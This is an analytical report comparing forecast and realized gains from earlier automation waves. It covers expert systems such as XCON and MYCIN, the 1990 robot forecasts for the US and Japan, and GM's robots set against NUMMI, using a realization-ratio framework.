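# Promised and realized gains from past automation, and what they imply for AI

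## The steps between a forecast and a benefit

Companies, analysts and governments usually introduce a new automation technology with a forecast of what it will earn, save or make safer. Some years later, anyone can compare that forecast with the outcome. Forecasters once expected a $4 billion market for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but Gill reported in *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) that the market was about a tenth of that size.

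Expert systems are one of four earlier waves of automation old enough for their forecasts to be checked. They sold well in the mid-1980s, and a shake-out among their makers followed in 1987 and 1988. Industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and move parts, entered car plants in the 1960s and attracted their boldest forecasts around 1980. Brooks (1988), in *AI*, recalled start-up business plans from those years in which robots would revolutionize the factory. Forecasts for self-driving vehicles, which steer and brake without a human driver, peaked in the 2010s. So did forecasts for early machine learning, meaning programs that learn to classify or predict from past examples, as opposed to the generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or actions) in wide use since late 2022.

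Vendors, market analysts, academics, government officials and large customers all made these forecasts. Alexander Jacobson, president of the software maker Inference, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Software Gang Puts ‘Experts’ in the Office*, that a second wave of computing would automate white-collar jobs. Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, passed on a notice of a $1,650 study in which International Resource Development expected revenue from all AI products to grow from $70 million to $8 billion in ten years. Marvin Minsky of MIT told the Associated Press (1986) that emotional computers were only a matter of time. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which has market figures for 1993, said that AI could raise productivity tenfold or more. Du Pont had 200 expert systems running and expected 2,000 by 1990, according to Time's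 *Putting Knowledge to Work*.

### What a forecaster can promise

In this report, a benefit forecast is a dated, checkable statement of the gain a technology will bring, made before anyone could observe that gain. Many famous predictions don't meet this definition. Those that do predict one or more of four things: units sold, a saving for the user, a gain to society, and a date.

Sales are the easiest step to check. In 1986 the consulting firm DM Data forecast expert-system software revenue of $385 million in 1988 and $570 million in 1989. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), a trade newsletter article, estimated the income of US tool vendors at $87.8 million and $104.7 million for those years. That is 23% of the forecast for 1988 and 18% for 1989, so the forecast was further off for the later year. The two totals cover slightly different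 things (the newsletter's includes consulting, for instance). A rival's estimate was about twice the newsletter's, which would raise the 1989 figure to roughly 37%, but the forecast was much too high by either estimate.

Sales figures don't measure how much a technology saves its users. Reuters had an AI program that sorted news wires into almost 700 categories, and the Commerce Department put the saving at more than $1.25 million in one year. Sales figures can also leave out use of the technology entirely, since a firm that builds its own system buys nothing. Systems that companies developed internally made up $171 million of the $350 million North American market for expert systems in 1993, according to the same assessment.

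Society's gain may also differ from the user's. International Resource Development expected AI diagnosis to spare patients unnecessary operations and tests, and eventually to leave hospitals half-empty. Patients and insurers would benefit, but hospitals would lose revenue. Society gains nothing from a saving that only moves money from one party to another.

A forecast is easier to check if it includes a date. The same analysts expected no widespread medical use for about five years, so readers could check that forecast in 1988. Edmund Berkeley gave no date when he wrote in 1949 of machines that would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, so his prediction could go unfulfilled for 75 years without being wrong. Brooks thought the expectation unwarranted in 1988 but conceded in 2025 that machine stenographers and translators now exist.

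### The economic terms

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up a decision's expected gains and losses in one unit, usually money, to see whether it is worth making. Later gains count for less because money in hand could earn a return in the meantime. Present value is what a future gain is worth today after that discount. At a discount rate of 7% a year, $100 million due in five years has a present value of 100 ÷ 1.07⁵, or about $71 million. At 3%, it would be about $86 million. The choice of rate matters more when the gain is further in the future.

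Gains across a firm or a whole economy usually show up as productivity. Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. Suppose a factory buys robots, so that its capital grows by 9% while hours worked stay the same, and output rises by 5%. Labor productivity has then also risen by 5%. If capital earns a third of the factory's income, the usual method credits the new machinery with a third of 9%, or 3 points, and leaves 2 points for TFP. Someone who checked a 5% forecast of labor productivity growth against the 2% rise in TFP would wrongly conclude that the forecast was too high. Measurement errors can also change over time. In the productivity J-curve, statistics understate productivity early on, while firms make investments that nobody records, and overstate it later.

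### The realization ratio

The realization ratio is the realized gain divided by the promised gain, for the same quantity and date. Energy economists call it a realization rate. In *Machine Learning from Schools about Energy Efficiency*, Burlig, Knittel and colleagues (2019) estimated it for building upgrades by dividing the electricity that schools saved by the savings engineers had projected.

To see where a gain shrinks, it helps to split the ratio. Suppose a forecaster promises a saving of s dollars per use and U uses a year, so that the promised gain is s × U. In the field each use saves only c × s. Users eventually reach a × U uses. Integration with existing work, checking and upkeep take part of the gross saving and leave a share n. Finally the gain arrives L years late, and its value at the promised date is only d = 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᴸ of what it would have been, where r is the discount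 rate. Dividing by s × U leaves

R = c × a × n × d

where R is the realization ratio. This is a bookkeeping device. It follows from the definitions by arithmetic, no published law stands behind it, and it predicts nothing until somebody measures the factors.

Take a promised gain of $100 million a year, with the delay set at five years and the discount rate at 7%.

| Factor | Value | What remains of $100 million |
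|---|---|---|
| c: share of the promised effect per use that holds in the field | 0.8 | $80 million |
| a: share of the promised scale of use eventually reached | 0.5 | $40 million |
| n: share left after integration, checking and upkeep | 0.7 | $28 million |
| d: discount for arriving late | 0.71 | $20 million |

The ratio is about 0.20, although no single factor in the table looks like a failure. A tool that keeps four-fifths of its trial performance in daily use is a good tool. Half the forecast number of customers may still be a large business. Most managers would accept 30% for upkeep, and a five-year delay is ordinary for complicated machinery. But at that ratio, a buyer who paid $30 million a year for the technology, expecting a net gain of $70 million, would lose $10 million.

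It is easy to count the same shortfall twice when filling in the factors. Slow adoption belongs in d, and a should record only the scale that users finally reach. If the forecaster already subtracted upkeep, n should not subtract it again. The factors also affect each other. A tool that performs worse than expected in the field will attract fewer users, so a low c tends to lower a. The factor n can be negative if a system costs more to keep running than it saves.

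Both c and a can also be above one, and so can d if the gain arrives early. In the example, use would have to reach two and a half times the forecast to bring R back to about 1, which does happen with some technologies. Brooks cites Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In these terms, d is low and a ends up above one, so whether the forecast was too high or too low depends on when one checks.

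Public health has a close parallel. Its researchers have long known that a treatment can succeed in a trial but do little for the population. *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (Glasgow, Harden and colleagues, 2019) reviews twenty years of a framework that separates the reasons. RE-AIM asks what share of the intended people take part (reach), how well the treatment works (effectiveness), how many clinics or schools and their staff take it up (adoption), how faithfully they deliver it (implementation), and whether it lasts (maintenance). Some evaluators multiply the five, as *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction* does for a device for treating shock in Zambia's Northern Province. Its shares for reach through implementation were 88%, 97%, 97% and 79%. Although each is high, they multiply to 65%, so about a third of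 the effect is lost even before maintenance is counted.

### Why the comparison is hard

Many forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. The consultants Arthur D. Little estimated in 1986 that "thinking" computers would be a $126 billion business by 2005. If that means products sold as AI, the forecast was far too high, since a later analyst put the worldwide AI market at $11.9 billion in 2002, according to KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future*. But the forecast is much harder to prove wrong if it also covers spell-checkers, spreadsheets and e-mail, which the Commerce Department credited to AI research of the 1960s and 1970s. The $4 billion figure has a similar problem. *Using expert systems in industrial marketing* (Stevenson, Plath and Bush, 1991) gives the same number for annual spending by US corporations in 1990. That is probably the forecast Gill had in mind, though the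 matching number is the only evidence, and spending by customers is a broader measure than vendors' revenue.

Vague predictions also make it easier for forecasters to give themselves good grades. The newsletter's editors reviewed their own predictions for 1989 and scored eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. Most were statements such as "the overall market will grow slowly". Their numerical projections, made only a year ahead, did worse. They had expected vendors to sell 400 expert-system tools for mainframe computers and 7,000 for mid-sized ones, but counted about 237 and 4,500. The size of the shortfall also depends on the unit, since mainframe tools reached 0.59 of the projection in units sold but 0.88 in revenue (about $22 million against $25 million).

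A harder problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the technology, so every realized gain is partly an estimate. Burlig and colleagues had unusually good data, with hourly electricity readings from 1,870 Californian schools, about half of which had installed upgrades such as new lighting. When they compared upgraded schools with the others by standard statistical methods, the realization rate ranged from 11% to 90%, depending on which controls they chose and how they treated outliers. They then trained a model on each school's consumption before the upgrade and used it to predict what the school would have consumed afterwards without the upgrade. This narrowed the range to between 65% and 102%, with a central estimate of 78%. An earlier version of the work, which the University of Chicago publicized as *Realization Rate* (2017), had put the figure at 24%, so in two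 years the estimate for the same program went from an apparent failure to a modest shortfall. Few firms that installed expert systems or robots kept comparably good records, so a single ratio for any of them should have a wide margin of error in both directions.

Gains also go to people the forecaster did not count. Competition lowers prices and customers keep the savings, so the makers' accounts understate a technology's value. The Commerce Department found that four publicly held AI vendors lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993, when an estimated 70–80% of the Fortune 500 used AI to some degree. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the moderator Burton Grad told the founders that everybody now had knowledge-based systems in their products but that the founders "didn't get the money out of it". A vendor's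 bankruptcy therefore does not prove that its customers gained nothing, though this evidence does not establish that they gained much. The Commerce officials called the value to users "difficult to quantify, but substantial", and without a figure it cannot be used as the numerator of a ratio.

The last difficulty is that the predictions people remember are a poor sample of those people made. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) could point to its 1983 report, which had said that expert systems would not revolutionize data processing. The market researchers at INPUT (1985) expected people to overrate AI and then undervalue it, a cycle Ada Lovelace had described in the nineteenth century. The *Los Angeles Times* printed DM Data's figures but warned in the same article that long-range projections for high-tech products had often been much too optimistic. Hardly anyone quotes these cautious predictions,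 because they aren't funny. People also remember the bold predictions as more extreme than they were. In 1988 Brooks wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete within a year, because people would simply talk to neural networks in English. Brooks reread the professor's paper in 2025, found a more general hope for machines that people would teach in "the language of men", and admitted having exaggerated the prediction.

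Picking the most quotable forecasts will make the record look worse than it was. Reviewers can avoid this by starting from a list made before the outcomes were known, as Gill did by tracing systems from a 1987 catalog. Even a fair list leaves another bias, called the optimizer's curse. A buyer who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, even if every estimate was honest.

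## Expert systems and the cost of keeping them current

Expert systems were the first kind of AI that companies bought in any quantity. To build one, a knowledge engineer interviewed people who did a skilled job well and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, compared the rules with the facts of a case and worked out what followed. Three invented rules for checking a computer order show the method:

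1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller board.
2. If the order has more than four boards but only one cabinet, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order has two cabinets but only one power supply, add a second power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive, four boards, one cabinet and one power supply. Rule 1 adds a controller, which makes five boards, so rule 2 adds a cabinet and rule 3 adds a power supply. No single rule connects disk drives with power supplies, but the engine links them by applying the three rules in sequence. This is forward chaining, which works from facts to conclusions. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and looks for rules and facts that would support it.

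Expert systems were attractive because a company could add a rule without rewriting the program. But if the manufacturer brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller, Rule 1 becomes wrong, and some customers will pay for a board, a cabinet and a power supply they don't need. Somebody has to notice the error, trace the extra power supply back to a rule about disks, and correct that rule without causing errors in orders for the old drives. This work grows with the number of rules and the pace of new products, and a forecast of sales or savings can easily leave it out.

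### The forecasts

International Resource Development forecast $8 billion in AI revenue for 1993, a figure that Laws circulated in 1983. In its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, the Commerce Department estimated the 1993 world market at about $900 million, which gives a realization ratio of about 0.11 for sales. The market had grown about thirteenfold, or 29% a year, but reaching the forecast would have required growth of 61% a year. Even 0.11 may be too high, because only a third of the North American total was money that vendors collected. If the same was true worldwide, vendors took in about $300 million, or less than 4% of the forecast.

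Large customers were as hopeful as the analysts. Schorr, who ran IBM's AI projects, told Time that the company had 50 systems running and expected the number to double each year for the next few years. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), by Edward Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii, described firms that they thought were already profiting from expert systems. But Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, had links to two of the leading vendors, and a book of success stories can't show how often such projects fail.

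The consultancy Butler Cox also turned in favor of expert systems at a bad time. In a report for the firm, Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983) had described them as "still at a primitive state of development". In 1987, just as the shake-out among vendors was beginning, Butler Cox told senior managers to act now if they wanted the full advantage. A few years later, Tech Monitor counted the marginal role of expert systems among the computer industry's biggest disappointments of the 1980s. The same article reported a new forecast that neural networks and fuzzy logic would grow from $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion by 1998.

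### XCON

XCON, used at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), is the standard example of an expert system that paid for itself. Customers chose the parts of a VAX computer from a list of thousands, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined incompatible ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which created a bottleneck, and three attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed. In 1980 John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University delivered a first version with about 750 rules. By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of orders for one VAX family, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik reported in *Expert Systems* (1986).

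The saving usually quoted for XCON is $25 million a year. Time printed this figure without saying who calculated it, and Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives the same figure without a source. Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox reported as hearsay that XCON repaid its development cost every few months. Only DEC had the records to calculate any of this, so all three claims probably go back to DEC, which also sold computers to people building expert systems. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984) described the project from inside DEC but gave no dollar figure.

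The claims are at least consistent with one another. XCON took more than 50 person-years to develop. If a person-year cost DEC $100,000, the total was about $5 million, and a saving of $25 million a year would repay that in about two and a half months. It is less clear whether the $25 million is the saving after subtracting the cost of upkeep.

The gain was probably large, whatever the exact sum. Customers paid only once their machines were running, so an order with a missing part delayed DEC's income. XCON made fewer such mistakes than the editors and worked faster. Its configurations were also more uniform than theirs, so DEC could tune its factory to them, a benefit nobody had predicted.

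Maintaining expert systems was expensive from the start, and Polit thought it was probably their largest cost. DEC assigned engineers to maintain XCON who mostly knew little about AI and had never used the system's programming language. They needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it alone, by which time it had about 1,000 rules. DEC later trained such staff with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

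XCON had 2,500 rules in 1984, 3,500 in Bobrow and colleagues' 1986 account, and 6,200 by 1987. The last increase is so steep that the 1986 figure was probably already out of date. About half of the rules changed every year, which at the 1987 size is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or a dozen every working day. DEC eventually designed a new programming language, mainly to make these changes easier.

In a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a programmer who helped bring XCON into DEC recalled that new rules would send the system into an endless loop and that staff would spend hours finding the cause. They eventually gave the rules a kind of clock that forced them to run in a set order, which defeated much of the purpose of using rules. The programmer still called XCON "quite useful".

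Of 2,500 rules that DEC added, half corrected or refined what the system already did, about 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% widened the job to include tasks such as cable layout. The rules for new computers and tasks increased the benefit as well as the cost. Bobrow and colleagues judged the cost of maintenance high but well worth paying.

### MYCIN

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to choose drugs for serious infections, never had regular users, although it did very well in tests. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. Eight specialists from elsewhere graded these prescriptions and those of each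 patient's own doctors, 100 in all, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most graders, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
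| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored well ahead of the average specialist but only two ratings ahead of the best one. The patients' own doctors did as well as MYCIN by the other two measures, though they often prescribed more drugs than necessary. The study used only ten cases, and the physician who chose them looked for hard ones. It is good evidence that MYCIN's advice was about as good as a specialist's, but weak evidence that it was better.

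MYCIN's builders had stopped working on it by the time these results appeared in a medical journal. They had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did, as they acknowledged in *Major Lessons from This Work*. They gave their reasons in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics.

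MYCIN needed rules for more infections just when two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money to extend a program that already worked was hard to find. Over the next five years a new generation of antibiotics came into use, and MYCIN's rules were soon out of date. Edward Shortliffe, who had led the project, later told Scientific American that unrealistic expectations were a major problem for medical AI.

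Nobody tried MYCIN on a ward, so its builders could only predict that doctors would have rejected it. Their next system, ONCOCIN, lends that prediction some support. It advised on chemotherapy, replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, and took five to seven minutes at the terminal. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981.

### How long the systems lasted

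XCON and MYCIN were famous, so they may not be typical. The best evidence on less famous systems is Gill's follow-up, which took a 1987 catalog of commercial applications and traced an important subset of them by telephone. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving.

A loss of two-thirds in five years is about 20% a year, if the rate was steady. At that rate, if a manager had promised ten years of savings from every system, the average system would have run for about four of those years. The company would have received about 40% of the promised savings, even if every system met its target while it ran. The true survival rate could be lower, because a catalog of commercial systems leaves out projects that had already failed. It could also be higher for later systems, whose builders could learn from the pioneers' mistakes.

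Gill's analysis suggests that many systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they missed their technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the organization's priorities changed. DEC faced two of these problems with XCON and solved them by training a permanent staff.

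Abandoning an expert system isn't always a loss. Bobrow and colleagues described a Xerox prototype called Darn, which diagnosed faults in a disk unit that took up 30% to 50% of a repair group's resources. After three months of work, the project paused for another three, and during the pause Xerox replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily exchanged circuit board. The change made Darn's rules worthless, but it helped the repair group more than Darn could have. A forecast of Darn's savings would have wrongly assumed that the old unit would stay in use.

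### What people knew at the time

A realistic estimate was available in 1986, when Bobrow and colleagues warned that the term "expert system" led people to expect too much, and that DEC had almost canceled XCON three times because the prototype kept making mistakes. They advised companies to choose routine tasks that take an expert an hour or two, to collect test cases before starting, and to expect to throw away the first version. They also showed that little of the work went into the rules. In the Dipmeter Advisor, an oil-exploration system, the rules and the inference engine took up about 30% of the program's memory, while the user interface took up 42%.

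Few systems were in full use. In 1987 Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal wrote in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* that theirs was one of very few rule-based systems ever to become operational. A 1989 INPUT survey found that 43% of applications were in production, but that companies were still testing more of those than they were fully using. INPUT also called the idea that ordinary users could build their own systems a "fiction". If that was right, a company needed specialists for as long as it kept the system, which fits Gill's finding about developers who left.

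In early 1990, a trade newsletter from Cutter Information Corp. estimated that several hundred mid-sized and large systems were working, along with several thousand small ones. Most corporate computing departments were still skeptical. The newsletter's editors had expected vendors to sell 70,000 small tools in 1989, but sales fell short. The bestseller, VP-Expert, sold about 30,000 copies, many of them to schools. The editors admitted that their past figures had usually turned out to be a little high, but they predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be even better than 1990.

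Small systems did not necessarily have XCON's problems. *Expert systems in UK business*, by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, updated a 1984 survey by visiting companies likely to have interesting experience. Most applications had taken three months to two years of one person's time, and upkeep was much less of a burden than for large programs in COBOL, the usual business language of the period. But even the most experienced companies had only 8 to 12 systems in operation. The two consultants did not aim for a representative sample, so typical companies probably had fewer.

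### Expert systems inside ordinary software

Sales of expert systems may be a poor measure of the technique's value. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, complained that calling such systems routine hid their success, since the achievements "disappear under the moving tide" of advances in computing. Phillips (1999) titled a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Shadbolt also noted that four of six landmark systems had never got beyond the prototype stage. But British companies had put many small systems into use, typically to diagnose faults in one piece of equipment, with fewer than 100 rules on a personal computer.

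Companies also absorbed the products. According to Software Memories, the vendor Neuron Data ended up at Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company, and Aion's owners merged it into a firm that a larger software company later bought. Programmers now call the core of an expert system a rules engine. American Express used the technique for credit decisions. At a conference in 1984, someone from United Airlines said that a pricing system built in-house was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The analyst who heard this took it for a slip of the tongue, and United avoided the subject in public long afterwards. If the claim was true, United gained more in a year than all US vendors of expert-system tools earned in 1988, and no sales figure includes that gain.

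Counts of systems vary just as widely. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, while Du Pont alone had expected to have 2,000. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that companies kept their best systems secret, so published records must miss many.

The gain from rule-based programming is its improvement over what programmers would have written without it, so not every rules engine in modern software counts as a benefit. At DEC the gain was large, because three conventional attempts had failed. In some British computing departments it was small, since d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found systems there that were very close to normal programming. Counting only products sold as expert systems understates the gain, while counting every program with if-then rules would overstate it, probably by much more.

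### Which factors fell

The effect per use (c) seems to have held up best of the factors in the realization ratio. XCON performed its task well enough, and Gill did not attribute the short lives of most systems to poor performance. The scale of use (a) fell furthest short of the forecast, reaching about a tenth of it when measured by sales, and zero for MYCIN. Counting expert systems absorbed into other software would raise the general figure by an unknown amount.

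The share left after upkeep (n) also fell, but the drop is hard to see in the records because a company that found its rules too expensive to maintain usually stopped using them, which shows up as a smaller a. Upkeep is also partly a fixed cost, so n depends on how much a system is used. DEC had put 80,000 orders through XCON by 1986 and could spread the cost of a dozen rule changes a day across them. A hospital that saw a few cases of meningitis a month could not have spread the cost of maintaining MYCIN in the same way.

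## Industrial robots and the reorganization of factories

Forecasts for industrial robots are easier to check than forecasts for expert systems because robots can be counted. Most American forecasters in the early 1980s also predicted the same thing, the number of robots at work in US factories in 1990. The USITC, a federal trade agency, counted about 50,000 robots outside the Communist countries in 1982, of which only 7,000, or 14%, were in the United States.

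### Forecasts for 1990

Congress's Joint Economic Committee heard that 100,000 to 150,000 robots would be at work by 1990. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983), written for the Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, forecast 50,000 to 100,000 after setting out five other forecasts. The Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association, expected 75,000 to 100,000. Sales figures from two investment analysts implied about 94,500 (Paul Aron) and about 122,000 (Laura Conigliaro). The University of Michigan and a society of manufacturing engineers questioned a panel of experts, mostly from companies that used robots, and their answers implied 150,000. The forecast of Joseph Engelberger, president of Unimation, the leading American robot maker, also implied 150,000.

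*U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, put the actual number of robots at 37,000. The story appeared in September, so if the count was from 1991, the 1990 stock was a little smaller and the ratios below are slightly generous.

| Forecast | Robots in the US in 1990 | Realization ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 0.74–0.37 |
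| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 0.49–0.37 |
| Aron | about 94,500 | 0.39 |
| Joint Economic Committee | 100,000–150,000 | 0.37–0.25 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 0.30 |
| Michigan panel | 150,000 | 0.25 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 0.25 |

Growth from 7,000 robots to 37,000 in eight years is about 23% a year, which is faster than most industries grow. Engelberger had expected 35%. The Hunts showed how much the 1990 total depended on the growth rate. Starting from 6,800 robots, growth of 30% a year gives about 55,000 in 1990, and 40% gives about 100,000.

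Annual sales fell even further short. The forecasts the Hunts collected for 1990 ranged from about 21,600 to 40,000 robots sold. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* reported 1,236 new orders in the third quarter of that year, a rate of about 4,900 a year, or 12% to 23% of the forecasts. Imports filled more than 80% of those orders, so American robot makers gained even less.

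The Hunts came nearest because they asked what companies would buy by a given date, industry by industry and task by task. They also listed obstacles to adoption. One company had advertised for a graduate engineer with robot experience and found only one applicant who had any. Buyers wanted their money back in two or three years, and small firms were unlikely to take the risk. The robot was also less than half the cost of an installation. In estimates the Hunts took from a government study, it made up 44% of the $125,000 cost of a single installation and 34% of the cost of a $2.5 million welding system with twelve robots. A fall in robot prices would therefore do little to lower the total cost.

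Even so, the Hunts' minimum was too high. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reports the trade association's estimate of 53,000 robots, so the United States passed 50,000 about four years late. A weak economy can't explain the shortfall, because output grew by about 4% a year from 1983 to 1990, and the Hunts had assumed 2% for their low figure and 3.5% for their high one.

Ayres and Miller surveyed 16 companies for *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (1981), asking which jobs robots could do, and extrapolated the answers to all of manufacturing. They estimated that simple robots could eventually replace about one million of eight million machine operators and similar workers, and that robots with basic sight or touch could replace three million. They thought this would take at least twenty years. The Hunts objected that potential replacement at no fixed date was a poor basis for policy.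 Such an estimate also leaves out cost and management, which turned out to be the main obstacles in the 1980s.

### The Japanese forecast

Forecasters in Japan did much better. The Japan Industrial Robot Association surveyed robot users in 1985 and forecast 161,600 advanced robots in the country's factories in 1990 and 327,400 in 1995, according to *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry* (Tani, 1987). The Associated Press story put the Japanese stock at 176,000, about 1.09 times the 1990 forecast. *News from the International Federation of Robotics* (1996) gives 387,290 for 1995, 1.18 times the forecast.

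Those ratios are probably too high. The forecast covered only advanced robots in manufacturing, but the later counts may include simpler machines. The 1995 figure also adds up ten years of installations without subtracting robots that broke down early. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000) warns that some countries report a much larger share of simple robots than others. But even if a third of the Japanese machines were excluded, Japan's 1990 ratio would be 0.73, about as good as the best American one.

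The Japanese also had an easier task, because they were forecasting five years ahead instead of eight or nine, and Japanese makers had already built about 85,000 advanced robots between 1980 and 1985. Tani's own model shows how uncertain the outcome still was. Higher wages make robots relatively cheaper in the model, so companies buy more of them. Makers then learn to build them for less (about 10% less with each doubling of output), and the lower price raises demand again. With wages growing by 2% a year, the model projected about 154,000 robots in 1990, compared with 86,400 with no wage growth and 282,100 with 4% growth. For 1995, the projections ranged from 117,500 to almost 1.2 million.

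The same mechanism helps to explain the American shortfall. A Commerce Department analyst told the Associated Press that robots had caught on faster in Japan and Germany because labor there was scarcer and more expensive. According to the department's assessment, the United States had plenty of semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots, along with old machinery that robots could not easily serve. Forecasters who extended a 35% growth rate did not account for wages.

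### General Motors and NUMMI

General Motors planned to use more robots than any other American company. It had 302 in 1980 and intended to have 14,000 in 1990, with nearly two-thirds of them installed after 1985. The largest share would do assembly, which robots still did poorly. The Hunts thought that robotic assembly on this scale would have to wait for better technology or a reorganized factory floor.

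Robots were a small part of what GM spent in the 1980s, so the return on the whole sum is weak evidence about the return on robots. Writers often credit Roger Smith, GM's chairman from 1981 to 1990, with spending tens of billions of dollars on robots, but the totals in circulation also include new models, buildings and ordinary machinery. In 1986 GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, put planned capital spending for 1986 to 1989 at about $35 billion, which he said was more than the stock-market value of Toyota and Nissan together. *The Modern Industrial Revolution* (Jensen, 1993) gives a total of about $67 billion for 1980 to 1990 by adding research to capital spending beyond depreciation. At the installation costs in the Hunts' book, which work out at $125,000 to $208,000 per robot, all 14,000 robots would have cost between $1.8 billion and $2.9 billion.

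GM opened its Detroit-Hamtramck factory in 1985 with about 260 robots. Reporters described robots that sprayed paint on one another and a line that stopped while engineers looked for software faults. GM also built a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, to make axles with hardly any workers on the floor, and closed it in the early 1990s.

The Hunts mentioned in passing that GM and Toyota were discussing building a small car together, probably at California plants GM had just shut. The talks led to NUMMI, a joint venture that opened in Fremont in 1984. Toyota managed it, most of its workers came from the old GM plant, and the same union represented them. It had far less automation than Hamtramck.

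Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, compared NUMMI with a traditional GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and with Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Framingham needed 31 assembly hours per car, NUMMI 19 and Takaoka 16. Framingham had about 135 defects per hundred cars, and the other two plants had about 45 each. NUMMI had closed four-fifths of the gap in hours between Framingham and Takaoka, and all of the gap in defects, largely by organizing the work differently. Across the assembly plants they studied worldwide, Womack and colleagues attributed about a third of the differences in productivity to automation.

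NUMMI shows that GM could have achieved most of the improvement over its old plants without robots. Compared with that alternative, the robots at Hamtramck may have added very little in their first years, or lost money.

Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, explain why GM found NUMMI so hard to copy. A relational contract is an understanding that no court could enforce, but that both sides keep because they value the relationship. At NUMMI, any worker could pull a cord to stop the line if they saw a defect. This works only if workers trust managers not to punish them for lost output, and managers trust workers not to abuse the cord. GM's managers could see the cord on a tour of the plant, but they could not create that trust in a company that had long treated its workers and suppliers as interchangeable and kept expertise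 in separate departments.

GM's heavy pension and health costs, the usual rival explanation, hurt its profits but can't account for differences in hours per car. Immature technology is a stronger explanation. The Commerce Department concluded that early American robots were often too complicated and that buyers expected unrealistic productivity gains from them. Hamtramck also built larger and more complex cars than NUMMI, so the two plants are not strictly comparable. These explanations can all be partly true, and a better-organized plant would probably have found the robots' faults sooner.

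Planners at the time seem to have given little weight to people in their budgets. In the installation costs quoted above, training was 2% of the price of a single robot and 1% of the price of the welding system. Training and the redesign of work are complementary investments, and GM's rivals had made much of this investment before they automated. Bela Gold, an economist whom the Hunts cite, had studied several industries and found that major new technologies fell far short of their expected effects. He attributed this to forecasters who looked at the new machine and neglected the rest of the production process.

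Car makers then cut back on robot orders. GMFanuc, the robot company that GM owned jointly with Japan's Fanuc, lost $90 million in orders from car makers, who blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash. GMFanuc's revenue fell to $103 million in 1987 but recovered to $223 million in 1990, when about 40% of its business was outside the car industry.

### Productivity gains after 1990

The first good estimates of what robots added to productivity came long after the forecasts. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Thriving industries can afford more robots, which would make a simple comparison misleading. So they also used the share of each industry's work in 1980 that consisted of tasks robots could later do, which the industry's later success could not influence. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points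 a year to labor productivity growth, which compounds to about 5% over 14 years. Robots also raised total factor productivity and lowered prices, so customers received part of the gain.

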